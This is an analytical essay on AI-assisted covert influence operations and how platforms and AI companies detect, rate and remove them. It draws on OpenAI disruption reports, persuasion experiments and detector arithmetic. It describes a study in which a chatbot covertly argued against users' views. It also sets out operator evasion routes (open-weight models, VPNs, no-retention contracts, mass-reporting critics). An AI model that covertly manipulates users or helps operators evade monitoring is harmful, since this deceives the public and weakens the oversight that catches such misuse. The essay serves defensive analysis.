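Operators' reports to their superiors often contain figures, but they are not a reliable measure of reach. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign against Japan's prime minister in some detail. OpenAI found that the campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views and that most of its tweets had no engagement. Its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI's evidence is incomplete because, according to the user's own report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. That admission is more believable than a claim of success, since the user had no reason to invent it.

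### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo published *The Breakout Scale* in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The scale has six categories and lets researchers compare operations as they find them, using public evidence about where the content travelled. The ratings in the last column are OpenAI's.

| Category | Definition | Rated operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in one community on one platform | None discussed here |
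| 2 | Spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | "Stop News", after OpenAI lowered its rating; the comments in "Bogus Bylines" |
| 3 | Reaches several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (low end); "Fish Food" (top end) |
| 4 | Leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it | "Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" (both low end); the articles in "Bogus Bylines" |
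| 5 | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | Triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None discussed here |

The scale records what kind of barrier an operation crossed, so a higher category does not always mean a larger audience. "Trolling Stone", which defended the alleged cult leader, had Facebook Pages with a few hundred followers and posts with single-digit engagement. OpenAI still rated it 4 because regional news sites in Argentina had apparently published some of its articles. OpenAI rated the Rybar case, which it calls "Fish Food", 3 because it saw no mainstream outlet pick up the content, even though one tweet had over 150,000 views.

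This also affects OpenAI's finding that operations that place stories in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. If "further" means a higher category, the finding is partly true by definition, because amplification by mainstream media puts an operation in category 4.

Some operations don't need a wide audience. According to the same Chinese user's prompts, operators in 2023 spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. If the purpose was to frighten him, it didn't matter whether anyone else saw them. The commercial operator that Anthropic exposed in 2025 preferred long, quiet contact with real users to viral posts. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* uses that case to argue that the scale suits operations that seek virality but misses those that build relationships. Anthropic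 had also asked for additional measures.

Analysts can use the Breakout Scale without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted, which Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents as an advantage. SKEMA Publika's *Maps without destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only by such changes, measured against what would probably have happened otherwise. SKEMA Publika is right about what the word "effect" means. But an investigator who finds a network two weeks before an election has no time to run that comparison, and she can at least use the scale to record whether the story has reached newspapers or politicians. She should report the scale's category as a description of spread.

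### Seven tweets from one prompt

The seven "Fish Food" tweets are easier to compare than most posts because a single prompt produced them all. OpenAI found six of them on X. The most viewed had over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

The views differ by about 2,600 to 1 and the followers by about 725 to 1. If views rose in exact proportion to followers, the large account's tweet would have had about 41,000 views, but it had more than three and a half times that many. Follower count accounts for most of the gap. The rest could come from better wording, the hour of posting, reposts by other large accounts, bought views or X's recommendations, and the published figures don't show which.

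The batch shows that AI-written text can get a large audience but doesn't always do so. It cannot show whether a human writer would have done better, since nobody posted human-written tweets for comparison. The wording also differed from tweet to tweet, and someone may have given the best line to the biggest account. OpenAI recorded the follower counts on 26 January 2026, which may not have been the day the tweets appeared.

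An outside researcher could improve on this with public data by comparing each tweet with the same account's other tweets from that month. If the large account usually gets 150,000 views, the AI text had no unusual effect on the tweet's reach. If it usually gets 15,000, the tweet deserves a closer look.

### "Dark Clark" and the schools in Lima

"Dark Clark" is the highest-rated of the 30 covert influence operations that OpenAI had exposed by October 2026, and AI wrote little of what the operation published. The operators worked from Russia, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America but also to influence domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

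The operation ran a functioning research centre, the Social Research Center, which described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on the region's relations with India (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators, using the name Mia Clark, hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to Lautman (2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*). OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, and much of the material appeared to be original work by employees who did their research in good faith. The paid staff did the writing themselves and the operators used ChatGPT mostly for internal reports, whereas in Moldova paid people had used ChatGPT to reword supplied texts.

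A hoax in Peru in May 2026 explains the Category 5 rating better than the centre's articles do. The operators reported that they had written to schools from an email address that imitated that of Lima's regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist whom Moscow has long used to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The Peruvian and Polish press then ran stories about the events that accused Ukraine of spreading extremism. Some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

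OpenAI confirmed that the stories appeared, but the published accounts of the events themselves rely on the operators, who told their superior that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. The politician's reaction fits Category 5. If schools did hold events on forged orders, someone could argue for Category 6, which covers concrete action, but an operator's report is weak evidence that they did.

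ChatGPT also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Antoniuk adds that some of the operation's false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Such responses show that journalists and officials noticed a claim, but not how many people believed it.

The operators also claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Investigators had previously linked both to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner Group. The "Dark Clark" operators may have belonged to Politology and been reporting their own work, or they may have taken credit for someone else's, as OpenAI found they did on other occasions. Lautman notes that OpenAI could not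 determine whether the same organisation was behind both operations.

### "Bogus Bylines" and the value of a placement

OpenAI announced the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" on the same day. Its operators pitched editors long English articles about the US-Iran conflict under the names of seven invented journalists. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write the pitch emails and draft internal reports. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's work for a client, but could not identify the firm.

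OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The total includes republished pieces, so the operators wrote fewer separate articles. They placed an average of at most about six a month.

The outlets' sizes are weak evidence of how many people read the articles. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but OpenAI's published findings give no readership for any article. A placement also proves more at some outlets than at others. NPR named two of the outlets, the UK-based Middle East Monitor and the community section of the American site Daily Kos. Daily Kos staff do not review community posts before publication, as Bot Mutiny explains, so a post there is more like a social media post than an article an editor has accepted. Investigators who rate an operation by its media placements should check how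 each outlet accepts articles before counting its placements.

The same operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2. ChatGPT helped with both, so the articles probably rated higher because editors had put them in front of existing readers. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that AI had helped make the language seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. That is plausible for non-native writers, although Iranian operators might also have hired an editor.

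### What changed when a fake news site adopted AI

To isolate AI's contribution, researchers need an operation they can observe both with and without AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies one such case, DC Weekly, the Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. Before 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from RT and the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit. From that date, they used GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to rewrite articles taken mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is certain because an article published that day contained a note that GPT-3 had generated it.

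The researchers collected all 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its earlier, busier period. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have overstated AI's effect. The researchers can't rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as hiring more staff.

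The subjects changed too. A classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 on how strongly it concerned a subject. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October might explain part of the rise, but both scores still rose after the researchers allowed for articles about Israel and Ukraine. They also report that topics became more diverse, with their measure of diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45. The measure is an average of per-article scores, so it mainly shows that a typical article mixed more topics.

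In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, so AI gave the operators more articles without making each one less convincing. It is less clear whether this extended the site's influence, because most of the articles served to make it look like a real newspaper, while the operation's purpose was to spread more than a dozen invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of the US Congress repeated one of these, about luxury yachts that Ukraine's president had supposedly bought, which meets the Breakout Scale's definition of at least a 5. The damage came from a small number of carefully made stories, and producing ordinary articles 2.4 times as fast would not necessarily produce more of them.

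### Persuasion by AI in experiments

Survey experiments measure persuasion directly, because researchers choose at random who sees a message. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed Americans articles written either by foreign propagandists or by GPT-3 arguing the same theses. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and they could match the original propaganda when a fluent English speaker edited the prompt or chose the best outputs. Operators now use a close equivalent of this combination of model and human editor.

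Later experiments tested conversations with chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt added up to 27%. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims in a conversation, but the most persuasive versions also made more false claims. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposing voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points.

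These effects extend from opinions to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also measured whether participants signed real British petitions after talking to a chatbot. But the participants in all these studies had agreed to take part and gave the message their attention, whereas people usually scroll past a paid amplifier's post in a second or two.

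Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much that difference matters. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

- **Stealth persuasion.** For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
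- **Control.** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **One open argument.** The chatbot had no such instruction for eight weeks, and then a chatbot in the final survey argued openly against the person's view.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open argument moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open argument would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the stealth chatbot by 1 point. The 1-point estimate ranges from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero.

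Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it connects to everyday talk about jobs and money, and after the first five weeks they added economic news and suggested questions to encourage such talk. Even so, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the stealth group. But even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The chatbot's remarks about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

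Participants in the stealth group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

### From a test to an election

Suppose 1.5 million people vote in an election, an operation's posts reach 300,000 of them, and half of those already agree with it. That leaves 150,000 people it could win over. An investigator who applies the 21-point shift from the open argument would estimate 31,500 changed votes, or 2.1% of the total. Applying the 1-point shift from the stealth chatbot would give 1,500 votes, or 0.1%. Both estimates use the same reach, so the 21-fold difference comes from the choice of experiment.

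The lower estimate is probably closer for most operations, and even that may be too high. Few Americans had firm views on basic income, while many voters have supported the same party for years. An experiment also leaves out the rival parties that campaign at the same time. Effects also fade. When Velez and colleagues had the chatbot praise social media in a side experiment, attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations at first, but the effect was only 0.101 three weeks later. An effect from a post in June may have largely disappeared by September.

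The experiments might also miss something. None of them tested posts from a neighbour or a friend, which a paid amplifier can offer. People also tend to judge a claim truer when they have met it before, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the concern that AI can repeat one claim across many accounts in different words. In a close election, 1,500 votes could decide the result, and Velez and colleagues make the same point about the small effect they found.

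Opinion polls can't settle what an operation changed. To detect a 1-point difference between people who saw its posts and people who didn't, a researcher would need about 39,000 respondents in each group, assuming the usual 80% chance of finding a real difference. Ordinary polls question about 1,000 people. The two groups would also differ from the start, because platforms show political posts to people who already look at them. Some targets who vote as the organizers hoped would have done so anyway.

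The operators' own schedule provides the best opportunity for a fair comparison. The Moldovan curators gave some districts a task two or three days after others, so for a short time one region had seen a message that another had not. A platform that knew the dates and which users had seen the posts could compare what people in the two regions searched for, shared or followed during the gap. TikTok shows videos across the whole country, which would blur the comparison, and three days is too short to see a change in votes. But the comparison would measure a difference in behaviour that view counts and the operators' own reports cannot show.

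## Removing a network and dealing with its return

A platform that compared two regions in this way would leave the posts up while it measured them. Someone eventually has to stop them, but that may not end the operation. In Moldova, similar clusters of accounts appeared after the platforms had removed most of the first network. Whoever chooses a response needs to know how easily the operators can undo it and who else it will hurt.

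### Seven ways to act

The speeds in the table are rough and assume that the investigation is complete.

| Action | Who can do it | Speed | Cost to the operator | Cost to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI accounts | The AI company | Hours | Low, since another account or model will do | Lawful clients of the same firm lose a service |
| Remove social accounts | The platform | Days | High for accounts with real followers, low for new ones | Wrongly flagged people lose their accounts |
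| Seize websites | Prosecutors with a warrant | Months | A few dollars for a new address | Low |
| Block payments | Banks and crypto exchanges | Weeks | High if people work for the wage | Delays to innocent transfers |
| Impose sanctions | Governments | Months or years | Loss of lawful suppliers abroad | Companies must check their customers |
| Expose the operation | Anyone with evidence | At once | Varies widely | Sincere people with the same views lose credibility |
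| Warn the recruits | Whoever knows who they are | Days | Loss of workers who did not know the sponsor | Low |

Removing accounts disrupts a bot network more than a network of paid people. About 200 recruits ran the 253 accounts that DFRLab collected in Moldova, and a recruit who loses an account still has her phone, her Telegram group and her wage. The curators had advised each member to keep three accounts, so they expected losses, but they could not quickly replace a removed account's followers.

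Late wages disrupted that network more than publicity did. The curator Adam had already paused assignments for lack of money when ZdG exposed the network on 4 September 2025, and he resumed them six days later. But small payments are hard to block. The organisers used bank cards, a sanctioned Russian bank and cryptocurrency, so a recruit who could no longer be paid one way could ask for another. Vote buying gives banks more money to trace and block. According to New Geopolitics' *Interfering from Exile*, authorities estimated that $39 million reached the bank accounts of thousands of Moldovans in 2024, while Telegram bots told people how to open an account and which tasks to do.

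Seizing Doppelganger's 32 domains and the RT bot farm's two took court papers and months of work, but a replacement domain costs a few dollars. Sanctions are also easy to evade by changing a name. DFRLab reported in March 2026 that Gagauznews, a site that carried sanctioned content into Moldova, had become Media Pulse Moldova and continued operating. Sanctions are still useful because they gave the FBI legal grounds to seize Doppelganger's domains.

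A warning would work best on unwitting participants, such as the researchers whom "Dark Clark" employed in Latin America. The Moldovan recruits would learn little from one, since Adam had told them the money came from Moscow. Investigators have not published a test of such warnings in any of these cases, so their effect is a guess. Operators also learn from a warning that somebody has found them.

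Operators can turn a platform's removal system against their critics. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described provoking the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filing thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the reports, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, and a search for his name returned impostors. The same user quoted an official who said operators had forged documents from an American county court to get a platform to remove something. A platform that removes accounts quickly on request will therefore sometimes remove accounts that operators want silenced.

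### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

That user's activity also contains the best-documented case of an operation going ahead after an AI model refused to help. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user proposed six elements:

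1. Post negative comments about her and amplify them.
2. Criticise her stance on immigrants, and send complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents.
3. Use fake accounts and local internet users to create pressure over the cost of living.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Stir up anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from China.
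6. Spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

The model refused, and the user stopped asking. At the end of October the user returned and asked it to polish a status report, which covered the first five themes, left out Inner Mongolia and described a campaign already under way. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, but apparently none were made with its models. On one account on the art site Pixiv, four of the five cartoons were labelled as AI-generated, so the operators probably had another image generator.

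According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. In November the same memes appeared with a new hashtag that meant the same thing in more idiomatic Japanese. One YouTube channel used both hashtags on versions of the same video, which suggests the same people had updated the hashtag. The campaign therefore continued after the refusal and the removals, though hardly anyone saw it.

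The refusal probably did little to hinder the operators because they already had the plan and plenty of staff. The reports mentioned 300 operators in the user's own province and equivalent teams in others. One report said that the provincial teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese open-weight models that they could run locally instead of using ChatGPT. OpenAI could not confirm this.

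The clumsy first hashtag is a small sign that losing ChatGPT did some harm, since a good language model would probably have suggested the idiomatic version. The operators' lack of an audience was a much bigger problem, and a better writing tool would not have fixed it. By the user's own count, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

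### What came back in Moldova

In the three months before Moldova's parliamentary election, TikTok investigated more than 90 leads, and in August and September it removed five networks with at least 7,593 accounts, according to its report *How we protected the safety of our community during Moldova's parliamentary elections* (2025). Worldwide, it had removed more than 40,000 accounts that year for their ties to networks it had already disrupted, so it expected operators to return.

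A different set of accounts became active immediately after the vote. *Information Manipulation and Democratic Resilience* (2026), by the Moldovan government's Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation, which had earlier described InfoLeader, counts 119 inauthentic TikTok accounts that published 5,588 posts in the last three months of 2025. Most of the content was AI-generated, and it drew about 50 million views, almost as many as InfoLeader's accounts had gathered by late September, with a fifth of the posts. The centre does not say whether paid people ran the new accounts or whether the earlier organisers were involved, so the accounts may have belonged to someone else.

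DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes another network, in which at least 25 accounts promoted a protest on 25 March 2026. Some accounts, which DFRLab calls seeders, published AI-generated videos of angry crowds, and others amplified the videos. The first posts also tagged local pro-Russian influencers, several of whom then called for protests themselves. Three influencers accounted for about 90% of the 26.3 million engagements DFRLab counted, but that total covers everything on the accounts, not only the protest videos.

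After the police and the media exposed the network, some of the posts disappeared. DFRLab could not tell whether TikTok or the account owners had removed them. Nobody protested on 25 March, but the accounts kept posting that day, and one called for a "national uprising". Meanwhile a new account had begun promoting the same protest, mostly in Russian, and gained over 140,000 views in a week.

The influencers are the hardest part of this network to act on. They are local people who already held these views, and DFRLab reports no payments to them. If TikTok removed them for repeating a call to protest, it would be removing ordinary political speech. It has better grounds to remove the seeders, because of their shared profile pictures and unlabelled AI videos. Moldpres' *Moldova's Intelligence and Security Service, Police, ANRCETI ask to block over 400* reports that the police, the telecoms regulator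 and the security service asked for blocks on 443 TikTok channels. The police said that 98 of them spread false narratives about Moldova's involvement in the war in Ukraine. This approach is blunter, because judging channels by what they post will catch sincere believers along with paid amplifiers.

Websites returned faster than accounts. On 3 October 2025 the Moldovan centre publicly tied the news site REST Media to the Rybar network. On 1 November the operators closed its web address and opened a new one. They deleted data that named Rybar but left Russian-language terms in the site's files. Copies of another exposed site, Hai TV, kept the same Google tag, a code that site owners use to count visitors. Copying an old site saves labour but makes the new one easy to link to it, so investigators should record these details before they publish.

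Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) shows how routine such returns are. Several campaigns recur in it every month. For three of them, Google removed these numbers of YouTube channels:

| Campaign | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| China-linked network on Chinese and US foreign affairs | 1,763 | 5,090 | 2,320 |
| Campaign linked to a Russian consulting firm | 505 | 224 | 463 |
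| Russia-linked campaign critical of Moldova | 23 | 5 | 598 |

Google reported removing 3,715 channels of the Chinese network in one entry of its *TAG Bulletin* for late 2025. Such counts don't show whether Google is containing the network, because a higher count could result from more channels or better detection. The entries also don't include viewer numbers for the channels.

### Acting early or watching longer

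A partial removal shows the operators which accounts the platform has found, and they can change the rest. Investigators therefore have a reason to wait until they have mapped the network, identified the people who give the orders and saved the evidence. In the Takaichi case, the user's account stayed open after the refusal, and two weeks later the user pasted in the report that revealed the campaign. OpenAI would not have seen that report if it had banned the account in mid-October. It does not say whether it was already monitoring the account.

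Delaying a network's removal gives its posts more time to spread. InfoLider's posts drew about 1.45 million views a week on average, so a month's delay would have meant almost 6 million more. An AI company can limit this added exposure by refusing the harmful requests while it continues to observe, and ChatGPT's refusal happened to have this effect. A platform can do something similar only by quietly limiting how many people see the posts.

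An approaching election changes the calculation because persuasion fades and operators who lose a network late have no time to build another. Suppose a platform finds a network ten weeks before a vote and the operators need four weeks to rebuild it, about as long as REST Media took to move. Suppose also that a post's effect fades by 16% a week, the rate implied by the side experiment in which a chatbot praised social media.

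If a platform removes a network ten weeks before a vote and the operators take four weeks to rebuild, they can post for the last six weeks. On polling day, their remaining effect equals that of about 3.5 weeks of fresh posts. If the platform instead watches for seven weeks and removes everything three weeks before the vote, the remaining effect is about a third smaller, equal to that of about 2.3 weeks of fresh posts. But removing the network at once is better if the operators need more than about seven weeks to rebuild, and a platform seldom knows how long they will need.

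The plan also fails if the platform misses its removal date. In Romania, TikTok did not report the largest network, of 27,217 accounts, until December 2024, according to *TikTok reports massive cheating in Romanian elections; multiple disinformation networks*. By then Georgescu had won the first round. Mistakes also do more harm when removal is late, because a genuine campaigner who loses her account three weeks before a vote may not get it back in time. A platform that waits should use that time to check the accounts by hand, so that it makes few mistakes when it removes them.

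### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. It said that 200 of them had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" about American AI and energy policy. These accounts blamed data centres for raising electricity prices and straining the grid, and some of their posts included cartoons of data centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. OpenAI had described a Chinese campaign on the same theme in June, and its report shows that the people running that campaign had prepared backup accounts in case a platform acted against them.

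X did not clearly say that it had removed the farm's accounts, although most people took its announcement that way. Deseret News' *Chinese social media bots push anti data center talking points* (2026) quotes X as saying that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy, which describes a general practice. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) said it was unclear what action X would take against the farm.

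The announcement also shows how exposing an operation can harm people who have nothing to do with it. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since the winter. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who once worked for Twitter, told Axios that technology companies wanted to use the "Chinese psyop" message to change the conversation. Elon Musk, who owns X, needs data centres for his AI businesses. That is a good reason for someone independent to check the finding, though it doesn't make the finding false.

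Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, welcomed the announcement as a shift towards exposing propaganda. Renée DiResta replies in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) that Twitter used to do this routinely. She worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that published more than 70 analyses of such operations between 2019 and 2024. Platforms removed the networks and often gave the data to outside researchers. The researchers then checked who seemed responsible and whether anybody had paid attention.

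DiResta's main example dates from October 2022, when Twitter released data on six networks that had targeted the US midterms. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes. Even 200,000 accounts may have failed in a similar way, and outsiders need to see the posts to find out.

The Stanford observatory has since closed, and the Global Engagement Center (GEC), the State Department office that countered foreign propaganda, no longer exists. In DiResta's account, the observatory's main work began after a removal, so its closure removes a check on the platforms more than a source of leads. Platforms still receive some outside leads, and Google credits DFRLab with two in May 2026, on Russian-aligned websites in Bulgaria and Romania. Platforms now largely decide for themselves how much to disclose. When NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, tested platforms' defences against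 fake engagement, only TikTok published detailed information on covert operations during the test period.

### Were the research bodies censors?

Critics regard the loss of these bodies as a gain for free speech. Their main target is the Election Integrity Partnership, a group led by the Stanford observatory that tracked rumours about the 2020 US election. The Federalist's *Purnell* gives the critics' account, in which federal officials sent posts to Stanford, whose researchers compiled a dossier and told Facebook and Twitter to censor the people who wrote them. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, accuses the GEC of working with foreign governments, charities and the media "to silence dissenting voices". Rogers called the partnership a "censorship-by-proxy operation". She told an audience at the Hudson Institute that the administration cares whether people can judge if content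 is authentic but opposes a "centralized thumb on the scale", according to Jewish Insider's *Public diplomacy head Sarah Rogers touts Trump admin’s balance of free speech* (2026).

DiResta's *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* (2026) responds with the partnership's records. She helped lead the partnership, so she is defending her own work, but the records have been public since 2023. The GEC submitted 15 of the partnership's tips, and 13 of those named a foreign state outlet or proxy. Researchers passed nine to the platforms. Platforms took no detectable action on 65% of all the links the partnership reported, labelled 21% and removed 13%. This summer a court dismissed a lawsuit by America First Legal, after years of document requests had failed to show that the partnership caused anyone's posts to disappear.

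These figures are strong evidence against the claim of mass censorship, but they don't address the narrower objection that a government office should not send Americans' posts to a body that can refer them to a platform. One GEC analyst did submit tweets about leaked video calls among American activists, while noting that the possible involvement of Americans prevented any further investigation. The objection is a reasonable one to referring rumours during an election, but a very weak one to analysing networks that a platform has already removed, which was most of what the Stanford observatory published.

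The two sides are closer on foreign fake accounts than they sound. On 26 August a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to investigate coordinated influence campaigns and map bot networks. Hybrid operations will be harder to agree on, because the paid amplifiers are often citizens who say what they believe, and anyone who investigates them will collect domestic political speech. Publishing every referral, with the evidence of payment or coordination, would let critics check whether investigators were acting on that evidence or on the opinions expressed.

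## How much AI companies can realistically monitor

Fewer outside research groups are checking the platforms, so more depends on what AI companies find among their own users. An AI company can read requests that platforms and journalists never see, but only those sent to models it hosts. What it learns about its users also depends on how they access the model.

### What a company sees through each kind of access

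Consumer chat users type into an app such as ChatGPT. Customers who use a programming interface, or API, send requests from their own software, often on behalf of their own users. Some businesses have contracts under which the AI company keeps no prompts or outputs once the model has answered. An open-weight model runs on the operator's own computer.

| What the company might see | Consumer chat | Programming interface | Contract without data retention | Open-weight model |
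|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Yes, until it deletes them | Yes, usually for a limited time | Only while the model is answering | No |
| Uploaded files | Yes | Yes, if the software sends them | Only while the model is answering | No |
| Payment data | For subscribers, not for free users | For whoever holds the account | For the firm that signed | No |
| Connection data | The user's address, or a VPN's | The address of the customer's server | The address of the customer's server | No |
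| Who posts the text | Only if a user mentions it | Only if a request mentions it | Hardly ever | No |
| Who earns money for posting | Only if a user mentions it | Only if a request mentions it | Hardly ever | No |
| What somebody edited before posting | Only by finding the post and comparing | Only by finding the post and comparing | No, since it has no copy to compare | No |

"Data Center Bandwagon", the Chinese campaign against American data centres, shows what an AI company can and cannot monitor. Its users uploaded a work report to ChatGPT that set out their aims and a plan to combine ordinary Facebook posts with paid advertisements. OpenAI could therefore read the strategy, but any advertisements they bought would appear in Meta's records. The users also asked for code to log in to accounts automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. Once such code runs on the operator's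 own machine, it can work without sending OpenAI anything.

When an operator uses a writing app built on Claude, Anthropic sees the requests as part of the app's traffic and would need the app's owner to identify the user who sent them. If the owner buys access through a cloud firm such as Amazon, that firm is another intermediary between Anthropic and the operator.

If a contract bars an AI company from storing a customer's conversations, an automatic filter can still check each request as it arrives. But the company can't review those conversations when a tip comes in a month later, or search them for similar requests across many accounts. A firm that sells influence campaigns therefore has a reason to want such a contract, though it would usually have to pass as a genuine business to get one.

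Operators also have a reason to use open-weight models, as some Chinese teams reportedly did. Yet the "Bandwagon" users used VPNs to get round OpenAI's block on China, then used its American model to criticise American AI. OpenAI could not say why, but convenience and better English are plausible reasons. Both will weaken as open-weight models improve.

### Screening everybody

Suppose a company has 500 million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to operators, and runs a detector over all political text. The detector catches 90% of the operators' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which would be a very good result. By comparison, the detector tested on Telegram wrongly flagged 16.6% of innocent channels in its hardest case.

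- Operators flagged: 5,000 × 90% = 4,500.
- Innocent accounts flagged: 499,995,000 × 0.1% = about 500,000.
- Share of flags that are correct: 4,500 out of about 504,500, or 0.9%.

More than 99 of every 100 flagged customers are innocent. Reviewing the flagged accounts at 15 minutes each would take about 126,000 hours, or a year's work for 70 people. A language model could review them much more cheaply, but it would be a second detector that makes its own mistakes, and it would help only if it detected something the first one missed.

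Nobody knows how many operators there are. If there were 50,000, about 8% of the flags would be correct. Looking only at customers who write about politics would not help, because the false flags already come from those customers. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 111,000 innocent accounts. To measure a rate that low, the company would need to test the detector on several hundred thousand accounts it knew to be innocent.

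A second signal helps far more than a slightly better detector. One such signal might be a batch of comments that later appears online under many different names. Suppose half of all operators show the second signal but only 0.5% of innocent customers do. If the company acts only on accounts with both signals, it flags 2,250 operators and about 2,500 innocent customers, so about 47% of the flags are correct. One person could review all these accounts in eight months.

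Requiring both signals reduces the share of operators the company catches from 90%, with the first detector alone, to 45%. Adding a third signal that half of operators and 5% of innocent customers show would raise the share of flagged customers who are operators to 90%, but the company would then catch fewer than a quarter of all operators.

### When two signals overlap

The 47% figure holds only if the signals are independent, meaning that innocent customers who show the first signal are no more likely than other innocent customers to show the second.

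Innocent customers flagged by one detector are often more likely than other innocent customers to show a second suspicious signal. Suppose the first detector flags customers who request many short political comments, and the second signal is writing prompts in one language for readers of another. Suppose also that half of the operators show the second signal, compared with 0.5% of all innocent customers. The innocent customers whom the first detector flags include translation agencies and marketing firms with foreign clients, so the rate among them might be 25%. The two signals together would then flag 2,250 operators and about 125,000 innocent accounts, and only 1.8% of the flags would be correct. An investigator who assumed the 0.5% rate still applied would think about half were correct.

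An analyst can test whether the two signals are independent by reading a random sample of 400 accounts that the first detector flagged, which takes 100 hours. About four of the accounts will belong to operators. The signals are close to independent if about two of the others show the second signal, and they overlap heavily if about 100 do.

The most useful second signals usually come from records held outside the AI company. In "Trolling Stone", the countries Facebook listed for the managers of the fake news pages matched those OpenAI had inferred from ChatGPT accounts. Innocent customers have no reason to produce that match, even if they request a lot of political text.

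### Seven measures in order

The table ranks the measures by what they catch relative to their cost. The ranking is a judgement based mostly on cases the companies chose to publish.

| Rank | Measure | What it catches | What defeats it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Following outside tips | Operators whose posts somebody has noticed | Operations that nobody has noticed | False and malicious tips |
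| 2 | Searching for linked accounts and comment batches | Teams that share prompts, tasks or quotas | Recruits who each reword a text alone | Staff read some innocent customers' chats |
| 3 | Sharing findings with platforms and rivals | The posting accounts, and operators who switch models | Open-weight models, and recipients who don't act | A mistake spreads to several companies |
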